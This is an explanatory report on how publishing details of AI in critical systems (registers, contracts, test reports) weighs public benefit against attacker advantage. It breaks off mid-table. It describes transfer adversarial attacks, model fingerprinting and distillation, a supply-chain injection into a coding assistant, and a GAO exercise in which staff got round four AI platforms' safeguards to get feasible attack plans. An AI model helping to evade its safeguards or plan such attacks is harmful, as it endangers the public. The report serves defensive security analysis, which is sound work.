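# Disclosing where and how AI is used in critical systems: public benefit, security risk and tiered access

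## What is published about AI in critical systems, and who reads it

Public bodies and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of essential work, such as running pumps at a waterworks, matching faces at a border and sorting sensor data for a military command. Much of this use is publicly documented. Government agencies list their AI systems in registers, buyers publish contracts, developers describe how a model performed in tests, and operators or investigators write up failures. Deployment transparency is the general name for telling people outside an organisation where it uses AI, for what, from which supplier and with what results. When the AI serves something essential or dangerous, publishing these details can also help people who plan to break into the system or evade it.

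### Critical systems, and AI in three of them

A critical system is one whose failure or misuse could endanger lives, essential services or national security. American law has a related, narrower term, critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, Congress defined it in 2001 as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health and safety. That definition fits a power station better than a police face-matching app, where the worry is that the app will pick out the wrong person or that officers will use it to search for people they have no legitimate reason to look for. The broader term, critical system, covers both.

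Many critical systems depend on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, describe such a plant in layers. From bottom to top, these are the sensors and valves, the controllers that drive them, the software staff use to supervise a process, the systems that oversee a whole site, and the ordinary office network. Machine-learning models that predict a value or flag an anomaly are mostly used in the lower layers. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in the office, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The two agencies and their seven partners advise almost flatly against letting language models make safety decisions.

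The Hwaseong water plant in South Korea gives a fair idea of how much the older kind of AI already does. Sensors run by the state water company, K-water, measure the quantity and quality of water from source to consumer and send the readings to the plant's supervisory control system. A model trained on three years of data works out the best settings, and the AI then applies them, for instance by turning pumps on or off. Another part looks for the combination of pumps that keeps the minimum pressure in the pipes using the least electricity. By the company's own figure, in K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, better pump operation has cut electricity costs by more than 5%. Visitors from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) also found AI controlling inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration at the plant.

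The border example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use to photograph faces, identity documents or fingerprints. The app sends the images to a sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare them with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

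The best-known military case is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project for labelling drone footage. It now connects data, sensor feeds and algorithms to speed up situational awareness, logistics and targeting while humans keep control, according to the summary of the Pentagon's plans in heise online's *Palantir*. Every American combatant command already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to military leaders that Maven would become a "programme of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026).

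### What security staff try to protect

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter, mislead or disrupt it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also counts points where an attacker could extract data. Adding AI usually enlarges the surface. A pump controller that used to take commands only from a control room may now also take them from a model, which may depend on a supplier's computers reached over the internet. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out remotely accessible, internet-exposed paths like this as the addition to worry about. The model's input data is another point of attack, because an attacker who can falsify a pressure reading may not need to break into anything else.

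Operational security means keeping from adversaries the details that would help them plan an attack or evade a system. Unlike ordinary secrecy, it mostly covers information that isn't classified. The definition in NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)* concerns "generally unclassified evidence", and a Defense Department version refers to indicators that an adversary could piece together in time to use them. The process has five steps: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. A security officer can therefore have grounds to object to a register entry even when every line is harmless by itself. But this objection is too easy to make, since almost any fact could help an adversary when combined with others.

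### Four kinds of record

An AI register is a list of an organisation's or government's AI uses. US agencies call theirs an AI use case inventory, and each agency writes its own entries in response to questions set by the White House budget office (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires federal agencies, "with limited exceptions", to file every year. The latest federal list has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In March, the public learned about the future of Maven, a Pentagon AI system, only through a memo that reporters had seen.

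Contract records are the tenders, award notices and contracts that public buyers publish when they buy something. Much of their wording comes from suppliers' bids. For example, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a September 2025 contract between ICE's investigative arm and Clearview AI, a face-search company. It gives the size of the company's database (more than 50 billion facial images) and the purpose of the purchase, which is to identify, locate and arrest suspects.

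Developers write model cards, which describe a model's purpose, tests and limits. System cards, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4o in 2024, do the same for a whole AI system. Both usually describe the product in general and report how it did in the developer's tests, but do not list which waterworks or police forces use it.

Incident reports describe what went wrong, or nearly did. They are written by operators, suppliers, regulators, accident investigators and outside researchers who find a flaw. They were the least settled of the four kinds of publication when *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reported on a workshop of officials, researchers and infrastructure companies. Cybersecurity had well-established channels for sharing warnings, but AI had no equivalent, and the participants wanted clarity even on what should count as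 an AI incident.

The same workshop report shows how patchy the whole record was. Its researchers searched federal inventories for AI in the water, energy and finance sectors, but these covered only the agencies' own uses. An agency that oversees water companies lists its own software, but not what private or municipal waterworks use. Nobody knew how many operators in these sectors used AI, or for what. The researchers' mainly American sources contained no current or near-term example of AI in operational technology in the water sector, though K-water had run its pilot at Hwaseong two years earlier. American utilities may have had none, but the public record was too thin to tell.

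### Existence, build and weaknesses

These records contain three classes of information. The first, existence and purpose, covers whether an organisation has a system and what the system is for. The second, build and supply, covers who made the system, which models, data and equipment go into it, and how they connect. The third, weaknesses, covers the conditions under which the system fails, the safeguards it lacks and any unfinished tests.

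One kind of record can include all three classes of information. ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify in the *AI Use Case Inventory* of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has them on one page. ICE gave the app's purpose as confirming people's identities in the field. It named NEC as the company behind CBP's matching technology and gave two internal system names. It also listed the app's safeguards. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, but the version that DHS posted in January 2026 listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, monitoring protocols, fail-safe and appeal process as still in progress.

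That last list shows why some weaknesses are riskier to disclose than others. A missing appeal process matters enormously to someone the app has misidentified, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it. A table of the lighting conditions and camera angles at which the matching fails would be useful to a regulator, but just as useful to anyone hoping to get past the camera. A rule that treated both weaknesses alike would either keep the missing appeal process from the people it affects or give attackers the table.

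Published information about build and supply also varies in detail. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from a scheme that certifies infrastructure projects, names BizData as lead contractor of a group of 16 smaller firms, with two working on autonomous operation, six on energy management, five on predictive maintenance and three on video. It also names the state procurement database that handled the contracts. The case study gives a would-be intruder a supplier to study. CISA and ASD's ACSC most want operators to guard much finer engineering detail, including network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and safety documentation, which they call "highly valuable to cyber adversaries" and say keep their value over time. Neither the Mobile Fortify entry nor the Hwaseong case study includes anything like that. A supplier's name can move from one class of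 information to another, though, because once somebody finds a vulnerability in the supplier's product, the name points to a weakness at every customer.

### Who reads them

Citizens rarely read a register line by line and depend on people who do. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, the consolidated federal list has been the basis of most analysis by researchers and most reporting by journalists. Brookings cautions that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. Careful readers can still learn more by comparing entries than by reading any single one. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* compared the separate DHS entries and concluded that Mobile Fortify was the front end of a much larger shared identity system.

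Affected people, such as a traveller whom the app has matched with a stranger's file, want to know that the system exists and how to contest its result. Regulators need to know its weaknesses, including those a supplier would not publicise. Competitors look for suppliers, prices and design choices. Another water company thinking of copying Hwaseong would want to know whether the 5% saving lasts and, even more, what went wrong. Operators also read their own suppliers' disclosures. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge them to require suppliers by contract to explain how AI is embedded in a product and where the model runs, and to expect a warning if a supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice. Most of this information does not need to be public.

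Attackers, from bored teenagers to foreign intelligence services, can read anything that is published. The U.S. Army's *Operations Security* tells soldiers that nearly 90 percent of the information adversaries collect comes from open sources. That figure is best treated as a rule of thumb for training, and it shows very little about how much any one document helps an adversary.

Because these groups overlap, a choice between publishing and not publishing is too crude. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that disclosure is a set of decisions about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. Under tiered disclosure, independent auditors, expert agencies and courts can see more than the public. Cofone and Strandburg are lawyers writing about algorithms that decide matters such as loans and jobs, where the feared misuse is an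 applicant gaming the score. They conclude that far less secrecy is justified than organisations claim. That conclusion may not fully apply to critical systems, because a saboteur at a pumping station can do much more damage than an undeserving borrower. Their suspicion of organisations that claim a need for secrecy should still apply, because a utility or police force that cites security may be hiding a bad purchase.

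Timing matters as much as audience. Publishing a flaw is riskier before engineers have fixed it than after. Publication is also hard to reverse. Outside experts, including some in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), had criticised the January entries. DHS later posted a revised inventory, in which CBP downgraded the risk status of a travellers' identity tool and deleted the safeguards section it had previously filled in, as FedScoop also reported. Readers of the new version could no longer see that section, but anyone who had saved the old one, including attackers, still had it.

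### An invented water utility

This example is invented so that it can use exact numbers without identifying a real plant. Suppose a regional water utility supplies 400,000 people. It has a small security staff and no AI developers, so it bought its AI system from an outside company. The system sets pump speeds based on pressure, flow, reservoir levels and electricity prices, within limits that engineers have fixed in separate equipment the AI can't alter. It also monitors traffic on the utility's computer network and raises an alarm at anything that looks like an intrusion. An operator on shift can return the pumps to manual control at any time.

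The managers are discussing three documents. The first is a register entry stating that the utility uses AI to control pumps and detect intrusions. The second is the contract, which gives the supplier's name, the product version and a description of how the supplier connects to the plant to install updates. The third is a test report listing the kinds of intrusion the detector missed. Customers and a neighbouring utility that is considering the same product have asked for all three. The regulator has a legal right to see them. The supplier has put the utility's name and a photograph of its control room in a sales brochure without asking anyone.

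## How attackers can use published information about an AI system

The water utility's three documents would help an attacker in different ways. The register entry might lead an attacker to pick this utility over another. The contract shows which outside company connects to the plant. The test report could help an intruder stay unnoticed. In each case, the attacker may have another way to learn the same thing. The better that alternative is, the smaller the added harm of publishing, meaning the expected damage beyond what attackers could do without the document.

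### Choosing a target

Attackers have limited time and staff, so they have to choose their targets. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a state adversary would compare targets by how much damage an attack would do, how easy it would be and how likely it would be to escalate the conflict. The paper is from ARI, an American advocacy group that wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure.

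An attacker would learn little from the waterworks' register entry. The damage depends mostly on how many people drink the water, which utilities usually publish on their websites, and attackers already know that waterworks have pumps. The new information is that software now sets the pump speeds from sensor readings, so falsifying those readings might disrupt the pumps. This is somewhat useful to a skilled attacker who was already considering waterworks, but almost useless to the many criminals who scan the internet for machines with a known flaw instead of choosing specific victims.

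A patchy register can also expose the organisations in it more than a complete one would. If only three of a country's five hundred waterworks list their AI, those three stand out to attackers in a way they would not if all five hundred had to list it.

Even without the register, an attacker can look in many other places. The utility's supplier has already named the utility in a sales brochure. Utilities advertise for engineers, and an advert asking for experience with machine-learning models for pump control reveals nearly as much as the register entry. Managers give conference talks about their new systems, and staff describe their work on networking sites. An insider can reveal far more than any of these sources.

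Locations are a harder case, because some attackers want to destroy a building. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and its state media described the attacks as strikes on "the enemy's technological infrastructure", as ARI reports. It is unclear whether published locations helped, but they probably made little difference. A state that can strike a building across the Gulf can also find a data centre, because data centres are very large, have heavy power connections and cooling equipment, and are visible from the road and in commercial satellite images.

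The work done inside a building is much harder to see from a satellite. ARI expects that in a conflict at sea an adversary would target the AI systems that support logistics, ports and troop movements rather than strike at random. To do that, it would need to know which building runs which system. A register entry saying that an agency uses a logistics model doesn't reveal this, but a contract that also names the hosting site begins to. The Iranian description is so broad that it fits a target chosen for its American owner at least as well as one chosen for a particular customer, so the attack is weak evidence that Iran had, or needed, that kind of detail.

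### Finding the supplier

An attacker who can't get into the utility directly may try the supplier that installs its updates. The attacker needs the supplier's name, the product and some idea of how the supplier connects to the plant, all of which are in the utility's contract.

Suppliers attract attackers because they have many customers. ARI points out that a handful of companies build the models that other sectors' AI tools run on, so a flaw in one model can spread to many of the systems built on it. ARI's example of a supply-chain attack is Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that programmers install in their coding software. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attacker did not need a list of customers, because the marketplace that distributed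 the product would have delivered the attack to all of them.

An attacker who has already picked a victim can use a contract record to identify its supplier. This is much more useful to a foreign intelligence service interested in one particular waterworks than to a criminal who will take any victim.

Even then, the supplier's name is usually easy to find. Suppliers publish case studies, such as the one about Hwaseong. Job adverts ask for experience with named products, engineers list product certificates on their profiles, and login pages sometimes carry the maker's logo. But version numbers and connection details seldom appear in adverts or brochures, and an attacker can use them to work out whether a particular flaw is present and how to reach it.

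Version numbers have also become more useful to attackers as AI models have got better at finding flaws. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, whereas a year earlier AI models were finding them in single or double digits. According to ARI, Mythos writes working attacks faster than organisations usually install fixes. An exact version number in a public contract can therefore lead attackers to a weakness soon after publication. The number goes out of date only if the utility installs its updates.

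### Preparing an attack on a known model

An attacker who knows that a target uses an AI model can try to make the model fail. The best-studied method is the adversarial example, an input with changes too small for a person to notice that cause the model to misread it. For example, a classifier can label a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a cat with high confidence.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain that what an attacker needs depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will fool it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker has neither kind of access, so they prepare the altered input on a stand-in model, usually one trained on the same public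 data, and hope that it also fools the real one. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. Owners usually guard their parameters and can limit how many queries a user sends, but a transfer attack uses the real model only once, when the attacker delivers the altered input.

A record that names the model helps an attacker choose a stand-in on which to develop the attack. If the utility's contract names a model with public weights, the attacker can download and study that same model, and what would have been a transfer attack becomes close to a white-box one. The name helps much less if the developer keeps the model on its own computers.

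The attacker may also be able to identify the model without any record of its name. Models differ in their phrasing, their mistakes and their reactions to odd requests. In model fingerprinting, an outsider sends chosen inputs to an unidentified system and compares its answers with those of known models. With enough queries, attackers can also train a new model that mimics the original, a technique called distillation, which ARI lists among the threats to AI developers.

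This kind of probing requires an outsider to submit inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can do that with a chatbot on the utility's billing page, so hiding which model runs it protects very little. A person who could feed readings to the pump controller and watch the result would already be inside the plant. ICE's face-matching app is somewhere in between, since a member of the public can be in front of the camera but doesn't see the list of matches. Secrecy about the model is more useful for closed systems, including many in operational technology.

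Of the utility's three documents, the test report is the hardest for an attacker to replace. Without it, an attacker could find out which intrusions the detector misses by trying them on the live system, at the risk of setting off the alarm. They could also bribe somebody at the supplier, or buy the same product and test it privately, which a state could afford but an amateur probably couldn't. Publishing the report would save them the time or money these methods take.

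### What it costs to announce a defence

Many organisations would like to disclose only that their model has some protection against manipulated inputs. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much that one fact helps an attacker.

Fenaux and colleagues assembled nine published transfer attacks and 181 image-classification models. Some models were ordinary, and others were defended, meaning that researchers had hardened them against adversarial examples, often by including such examples in their training. Eighteen models served as stand-ins and the other 163 as targets. About half of the targets were CIFAR-10 models, which sort tiny pictures into ten classes, and the rest were ImageNet models, which sort larger photographs into a thousand. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 parts in 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 parts in 255 on ImageNet. For each combination, the researchers counted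 how often the target got the picture wrong.

Attacks worked better when the attacker's stand-in model was of the same kind as the target, either ordinary or defended. On CIFAR-10, ordinary models misread 77% of the pictures on average when the attacker had used an ordinary stand-in, and at most 28% when the stand-in was defended. The gap was much smaller for defended models, which misread 15% of pictures altered with an ordinary stand-in and 19% to 21% of those altered with a defended one. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, with narrower gaps, except that the two weakest of the nine attacks worked better with an ordinary stand-in even against defended models.

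Fenaux and colleagues also took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, and used each as a stand-in against the others. They found no consistent relation between how robust a stand-in was and how well its altered pictures fooled the other models. An attacker who expects a defended target can therefore practise on almost any defended model.

Game theory can help decide whether the defender should announce its choice of model. The defender runs either an ordinary model or a defended one, and the attacker prepares on either an ordinary stand-in or a defended one. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. If the defender keeps quiet, neither side knows what the other has picked, so the game is simultaneous. The expected outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. If the defender announces its choice, the attacker can pick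 the best reply, which makes this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The defender's loss from announcing is how much better the attacker does in the leader-follower game than in the simultaneous one.

One of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, gives these results on ImageNet. The figures are the percentages of pictures that the target gets wrong, so higher figures mean a more successful attack.

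| | Defender runs an ordinary model | Defender runs a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an ordinary stand-in | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended stand-in | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the leader-follower game, if the defender announces an ordinary model, the attacker uses an ordinary stand-in and scores 58.16. If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended stand-in and scores 36.41. The defender wants the attacker's score to be low, so it announces a defended model.

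When the choice is secret, always running the defended model is no longer quite the best plan. An attacker who was sure of it would always use a defended stand-in, and the defender could then do a little better by switching to an ordinary model, at 34.84. But an attacker who saw the switch coming would go back to the ordinary stand-in and score 58.16. The defender's best answer is to randomise. Let q be the share of the time that it runs the ordinary model. The attacker's average score is then

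58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) with an ordinary stand-in, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) with a defended one.

The two are equal, at 36.07, when q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.53%. If q were smaller, the defended stand-in would score more than 36.07, and if q were larger, the ordinary one would. So 36.07 is the lowest score the defender can hold a competent attacker to. Announcing the choice raises it by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.41, which means 34 more mistakes in every 10,000 pictures.

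Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on both image sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. Those figures assume that the attacker has only one attack available. When the attacker could also choose among the nine, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

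### Why the cost was so small

An attacker with no information about a system can assume it is defended. In the table, a defended stand-in scores 36.41 if that guess is right and 34.84 if it is wrong, a difference of only 1.57 points. An ordinary stand-in scores 58.16 if the attacker correctly guesses that the system is undefended, and 30.01 if the guess is wrong. Most defenders who care about attacks will run a defended model most of the time, and attackers can work that out without being told.

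Keeping a model's defences secret helps more against attackers who guess wrongly about them. An attacker who uses an ordinary stand-in against a defended model scores 30.01, 6.4 points less than if they knew it was defended. This mistake was common until recently, at least among researchers. Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only ordinary stand-ins, and Fenaux and colleagues calculate that these benchmarks understated the threat to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. Attackers who have read their paper can avoid the mistake, so this benefit of secrecy will probably shrink.

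Even the 0.34 points have less to do with the attack than they first seem to. Models also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, and on ImageNet the defended models made more of them (28.34% against 24.22%), since hardening a model tends to reduce its accuracy. Subtracting these mistakes changes the four figures in the table to 33.94 and 1.67 in the upper row and 10.62 and 8.07 in the lower. The defended model is then better for the defender whichever stand-in the attacker picks, so the defender has no reason to randomise and loses nothing by disclosing its choice. The same subtraction removes the loss from disclosure in seven of the eleven cases. In those seven, secrecy had let the defender sometimes run the model that is more accurate on unaltered pictures without attackers taking full advantage.

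In a game like this one, the defender can publish the odds of its best random strategy without helping the attacker, as long as it keeps each draw secret. Fenaux and colleagues let the leader announce only a definite choice. Suppose the defender instead announces that it runs an ordinary model on a random 21.53% of pictures, without saying which ones. An attacker who knows this can do the two sums above and gets 36.07 from either stand-in, the same as without the announcement. This is true of any game of this kind in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because the best random strategy already allows for an opponent who makes the best possible reply.

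A system can meet that condition if it picks a model at random for each image. This is harder for a waterworks that picks a model at random once and uses it for ten years, because attackers have all that time to find out which model it picked.

Image classifiers are also an imperfect guide to critical systems. Fenaux and colleagues chose them because a decade of research has produced many public models and attacks to test. In their experiments the attacker edits the image file directly. A real attacker would have to cope with light and angles to fool a camera, or get access to a sensor to falsify a pressure reading. Transfer attacks also work partly because the stand-in model and the target were trained on the same public images. A pump model trained on three years of one plant's own readings has no public equivalent. On these points the study probably overstates what an outsider could do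 to the water utility.

The study by Fenaux and colleagues could understate the danger of disclosure in some respects. Its defender discloses only whether a defence exists. A document that named the defence and listed the inputs that get past it would give away far more, and the figure of 1.04 points puts no limit on how much that would help an attacker. The percentage of misread pictures is also a poor measure of harm, because a single false reading at a pumping station could matter more than a thousand misread photographs. The result better supports the narrow conclusion that the bare statement "our model has a defence" is of little use to an attacker who would have assumed one. Fenaux and colleagues interpret it more broadly, as an indicator of a general conflict between transparency and security.

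### Combining records

Records that look harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called the mosaic effect. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the fitness app Strava's world map of its users' exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases, which no single user's route had revealed. The journalists who compared DHS's separate entries on Mobile Fortify used the same method for a public purpose, and analysts can read military contract notices in the same way.

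An attacker might combine published information about the water utility as follows. The register entry shows that an AI system controls the pumps, and an award notice names the supplier. The supplier advertises for a support engineer with experience of a particular remote-access product. Some months later, the maker of that product publishes a warning about a flaw in it. Each publisher had a good reason to publish and none saw the others' documents, but a patient reader of all four now has a rough idea of how to break into the plant's systems.

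The utility controls only the register entry and part of the contract in this chain. The maker has to publish the warning because other customers need it to protect themselves, and the supplier writes its own adverts. Removing the register entry wouldn't break the chain, because the brochure contains much the same information. Withholding how the supplier connects might have broken it if the advert had not already revealed this. So an official who cites the mosaic effect as a reason not to publish something should be able to name the other pieces, say where an attacker would find them and explain what this piece adds.

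Attackers also combine public facts with stolen ones. For example, on 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that involved the company's own AI tool. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). Binance published a detailed account the following week, in which co-chief executive Richard Teng called the attack "a campaign built over many months" (Claims Journal, *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist*, 2026).

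The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who their colleagues were. In September someone posing as a project director saw from a second engineer's profile that they worked at Binance and contacted them through a job-hunting platform. After several rounds of interviews with a fake company, the second engineer downloaded a "coding assignment" that contained malware.

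On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets began sending out money. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have managed all the other steps without AI.

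The evidence suggests that the attackers learned about the AI tool through infiltration rather than from public records. The only public fact known to have helped them was the second engineer's employer, which was listed on a job-hunting profile. They learned the wallet team's roles from one infected computer and reached the AI tool from inside another. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's account at length but does not report how the attackers first heard of the tool, so a public source remains possible. Public knowledge that the tool existed would hardly have mattered, because anyone could have guessed in 2026 that a large technology company had internal AI tools. It was more valuable to know that this tool offered a way from one engineer's machine to two others, which a register entry about its existence and purpose would not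 have revealed.

The Binance case is an imperfect model for a waterworks, because Binance is a financial company and its attackers were after money, but it does show how much determined attackers can find out without registers. Similarly, ARI thinks major adversaries may be able to disrupt the systems that control the power grid, because the Chinese-linked groups Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon have already infiltrated American networks. Someone already inside a utility's network can read the contract there.

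### What capable AI models change

To put a mosaic together, an attacker used to have to find the award notice, the advert and the flaw warning among thousands of documents and notice that they belonged together. The effort this took gave some protection, but AI has made the task much easier.

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the four most used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for help with attacks that would harm national security or the economy. GAO released the results on 18 November. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded, for instance by refusing or by suspending the account, but the staff got round them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with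 experts to check that the plans were viable. GAO notes that the information "wasn't new", but the platforms brought it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

The attacks in these tests were physical, two of them on the electrical grid, and GAO did not test whether AI registers or contracts would help an attacker. GAO also warns that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience. Even so, finding and combining scattered facts is the same kind of task whether the target is a substation or a pump controller.

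AI models can now collate scattered public information with little effort, which weakens the case for keeping some facts secret and strengthens it for others. A public register helps attackers less than it once did, because a model can assemble much the same list from brochures, adverts and trade magazines. But any fact missing from the public record becomes more valuable to attackers, who can now easily fill in everything around it. Hiding the utility's register entry therefore achieves less than it did a few years ago, while publishing its test report, which lists the intrusions the system missed, would help attackers more.

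The change also matters more for attackers with few resources. Foreign intelligence services already employed people to read contract notices, so these tools save them time. A lone attacker with no staff can now do work that used to be out of reach. Estimates made before these tools were common are likely to undercount such attackers when assessing who could exploit a given document.

Defenders can use the same tools. Before publishing, the utility could give an AI model the draft entry and everything already public about the plant, and ask what an outsider could now conclude. The public material should include the supplier's adverts and the utility's old press releases, since an attacker will read those too. This would show the utility which sentences in the draft reveal something new and which repeat what is already public.

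## What the public gains from disclosure

A public body deciding whether to publish a record has to weigh the help it would give attackers against the good that other readers would do with it. Outside experts find flaws that the maker missed, and buyers and voters learn that a product disappoints. Auditors check official claims against the facts, and operators learn from each other's experience. The evidence for these gains is strongest in computer security, where people have argued about openness for more than a century, and weakest for operators learning from one another.

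### Kerckhoffs's principle

In an 1883 study of military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Armies lose machines and manuals, and soldiers change sides, so the designer should assume that the other side has the design. The only secret is the key, a short piece of information that sender and receiver share and that Kerckhoffs said they must be able to change at will. Losing a key exposes some messages until somebody replaces it, whereas losing a design that had to stay secret means designing a new system.

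Security by obscurity, the opposite of disclosure, means protecting a system by keeping its design secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why security researchers came to distrust it. They concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's job somewhat harder. But an organisation that treats secrecy as its main defence feels safer than it is, and has little left to protect it once the secret gets out. Secrecy also tends to make systems worse over time, because outsiders can't test them and other designers can't learn from their mistakes.

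This view comes largely from experience in cryptography. NIST chooses encryption standards through competitions in which entrants must publish their full designs so that anyone can try to break them. SIKE, a leading entrant, was meant to resist quantum computers, but researchers broke its underlying method before NIST had adopted it as a standard.

Hall and colleagues' longer example is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to release records such as film-viewing histories and census data with the names removed, believing that this protected the people in them. Critics doubted it, but practice changed only after researchers, mostly around the 2000s, showed that they could identify people in the published data. Open scrutiny corrected a mistake many organisations were making, but it could not undo the releases.

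Openness doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Thousands of cryptographers have a professional interest in breaking a new cipher, but the only people who study a pump controller at one waterworks may be its owner and its attackers.

### A weapons scanner and its two test reports

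Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner used in schools, hospitals and stadiums. It uses AI to tell weapons from harmless objects such as keys and laptops, so that visitors don't have to empty their pockets. Its maker, the American company Evolv, cited security as its reason for keeping test results from the public, which makes the scanner a good case for judging that reason.

NCS4, a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner and wrote two reports in 2022. The public one gave it 2.84 points out of 3. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the private one gave it only 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. Evolv's chief executive had said the year before that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". WCNC Charlotte reports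 that NCS4 released the private report by mistake after a records request from IPVM, a trade publication that covers surveillance equipment.

IPVM also obtained emails showing that Evolv employees had struck passages from a draft report, including the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 told the BBC that it had used the marked-up draft to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. The testers had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

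Evolv told the BBC that publishing the details would give people "a blueprint" for getting past the scanner. In an August 2022 post, *Responsible Security and Public Transparency*, the company cited the man who boarded a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with a non-metallic bomb in his underwear. He had learned from online research and scouting trips that airport checks would probably not find it. Evolv had also surveyed its customers, and 96% said the public should not have access to any information about detection performance. In March 2024 the company's security advisory board, which includes a former Director of National Intelligence and a former head of US airport security, called IPVM's reporting irresponsible and argued that such details belong with people who need them to do their jobs.

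This is a good argument for withholding the list of knives that got through, but a much weaker one for withholding the failure rate. The bomber had gone to look at the checkpoints himself, and anyone can work out without a leaked report that metal detectors miss things that aren't metal. The survey result is also less impressive than it looks. Evolv didn't say how many people responded, and customers could already ask for the full results under a non-disclosure agreement. They therefore had nothing to lose from secrecy, while publication might have led to awkward questions from visitors.

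The BBC published the 42% figure and the score of 1.3, so readers could see that the claim to detect all weapons was false. Attackers could also learn that some large knives got through, which is of some use to them, but the BBC did not name those knives.

### What New York's figures showed

In March 2024 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a plan to test weapons scanners in the subway, with a demonstration of an Evolv machine. He said hospitals and companies had told him the technology was meeting expectations. The city already had figures from one of its hospitals, Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) published them after a records request to the city's hospital system.

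The subway test ran for 30 days that summer at 20 stations. The police released the results two months after it ended, following repeated requests from reporters, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024).

| | Jacobi hospital, seven months of 2022 | Subway, 30 days of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People or scans | about 194,000 | 2,749 |
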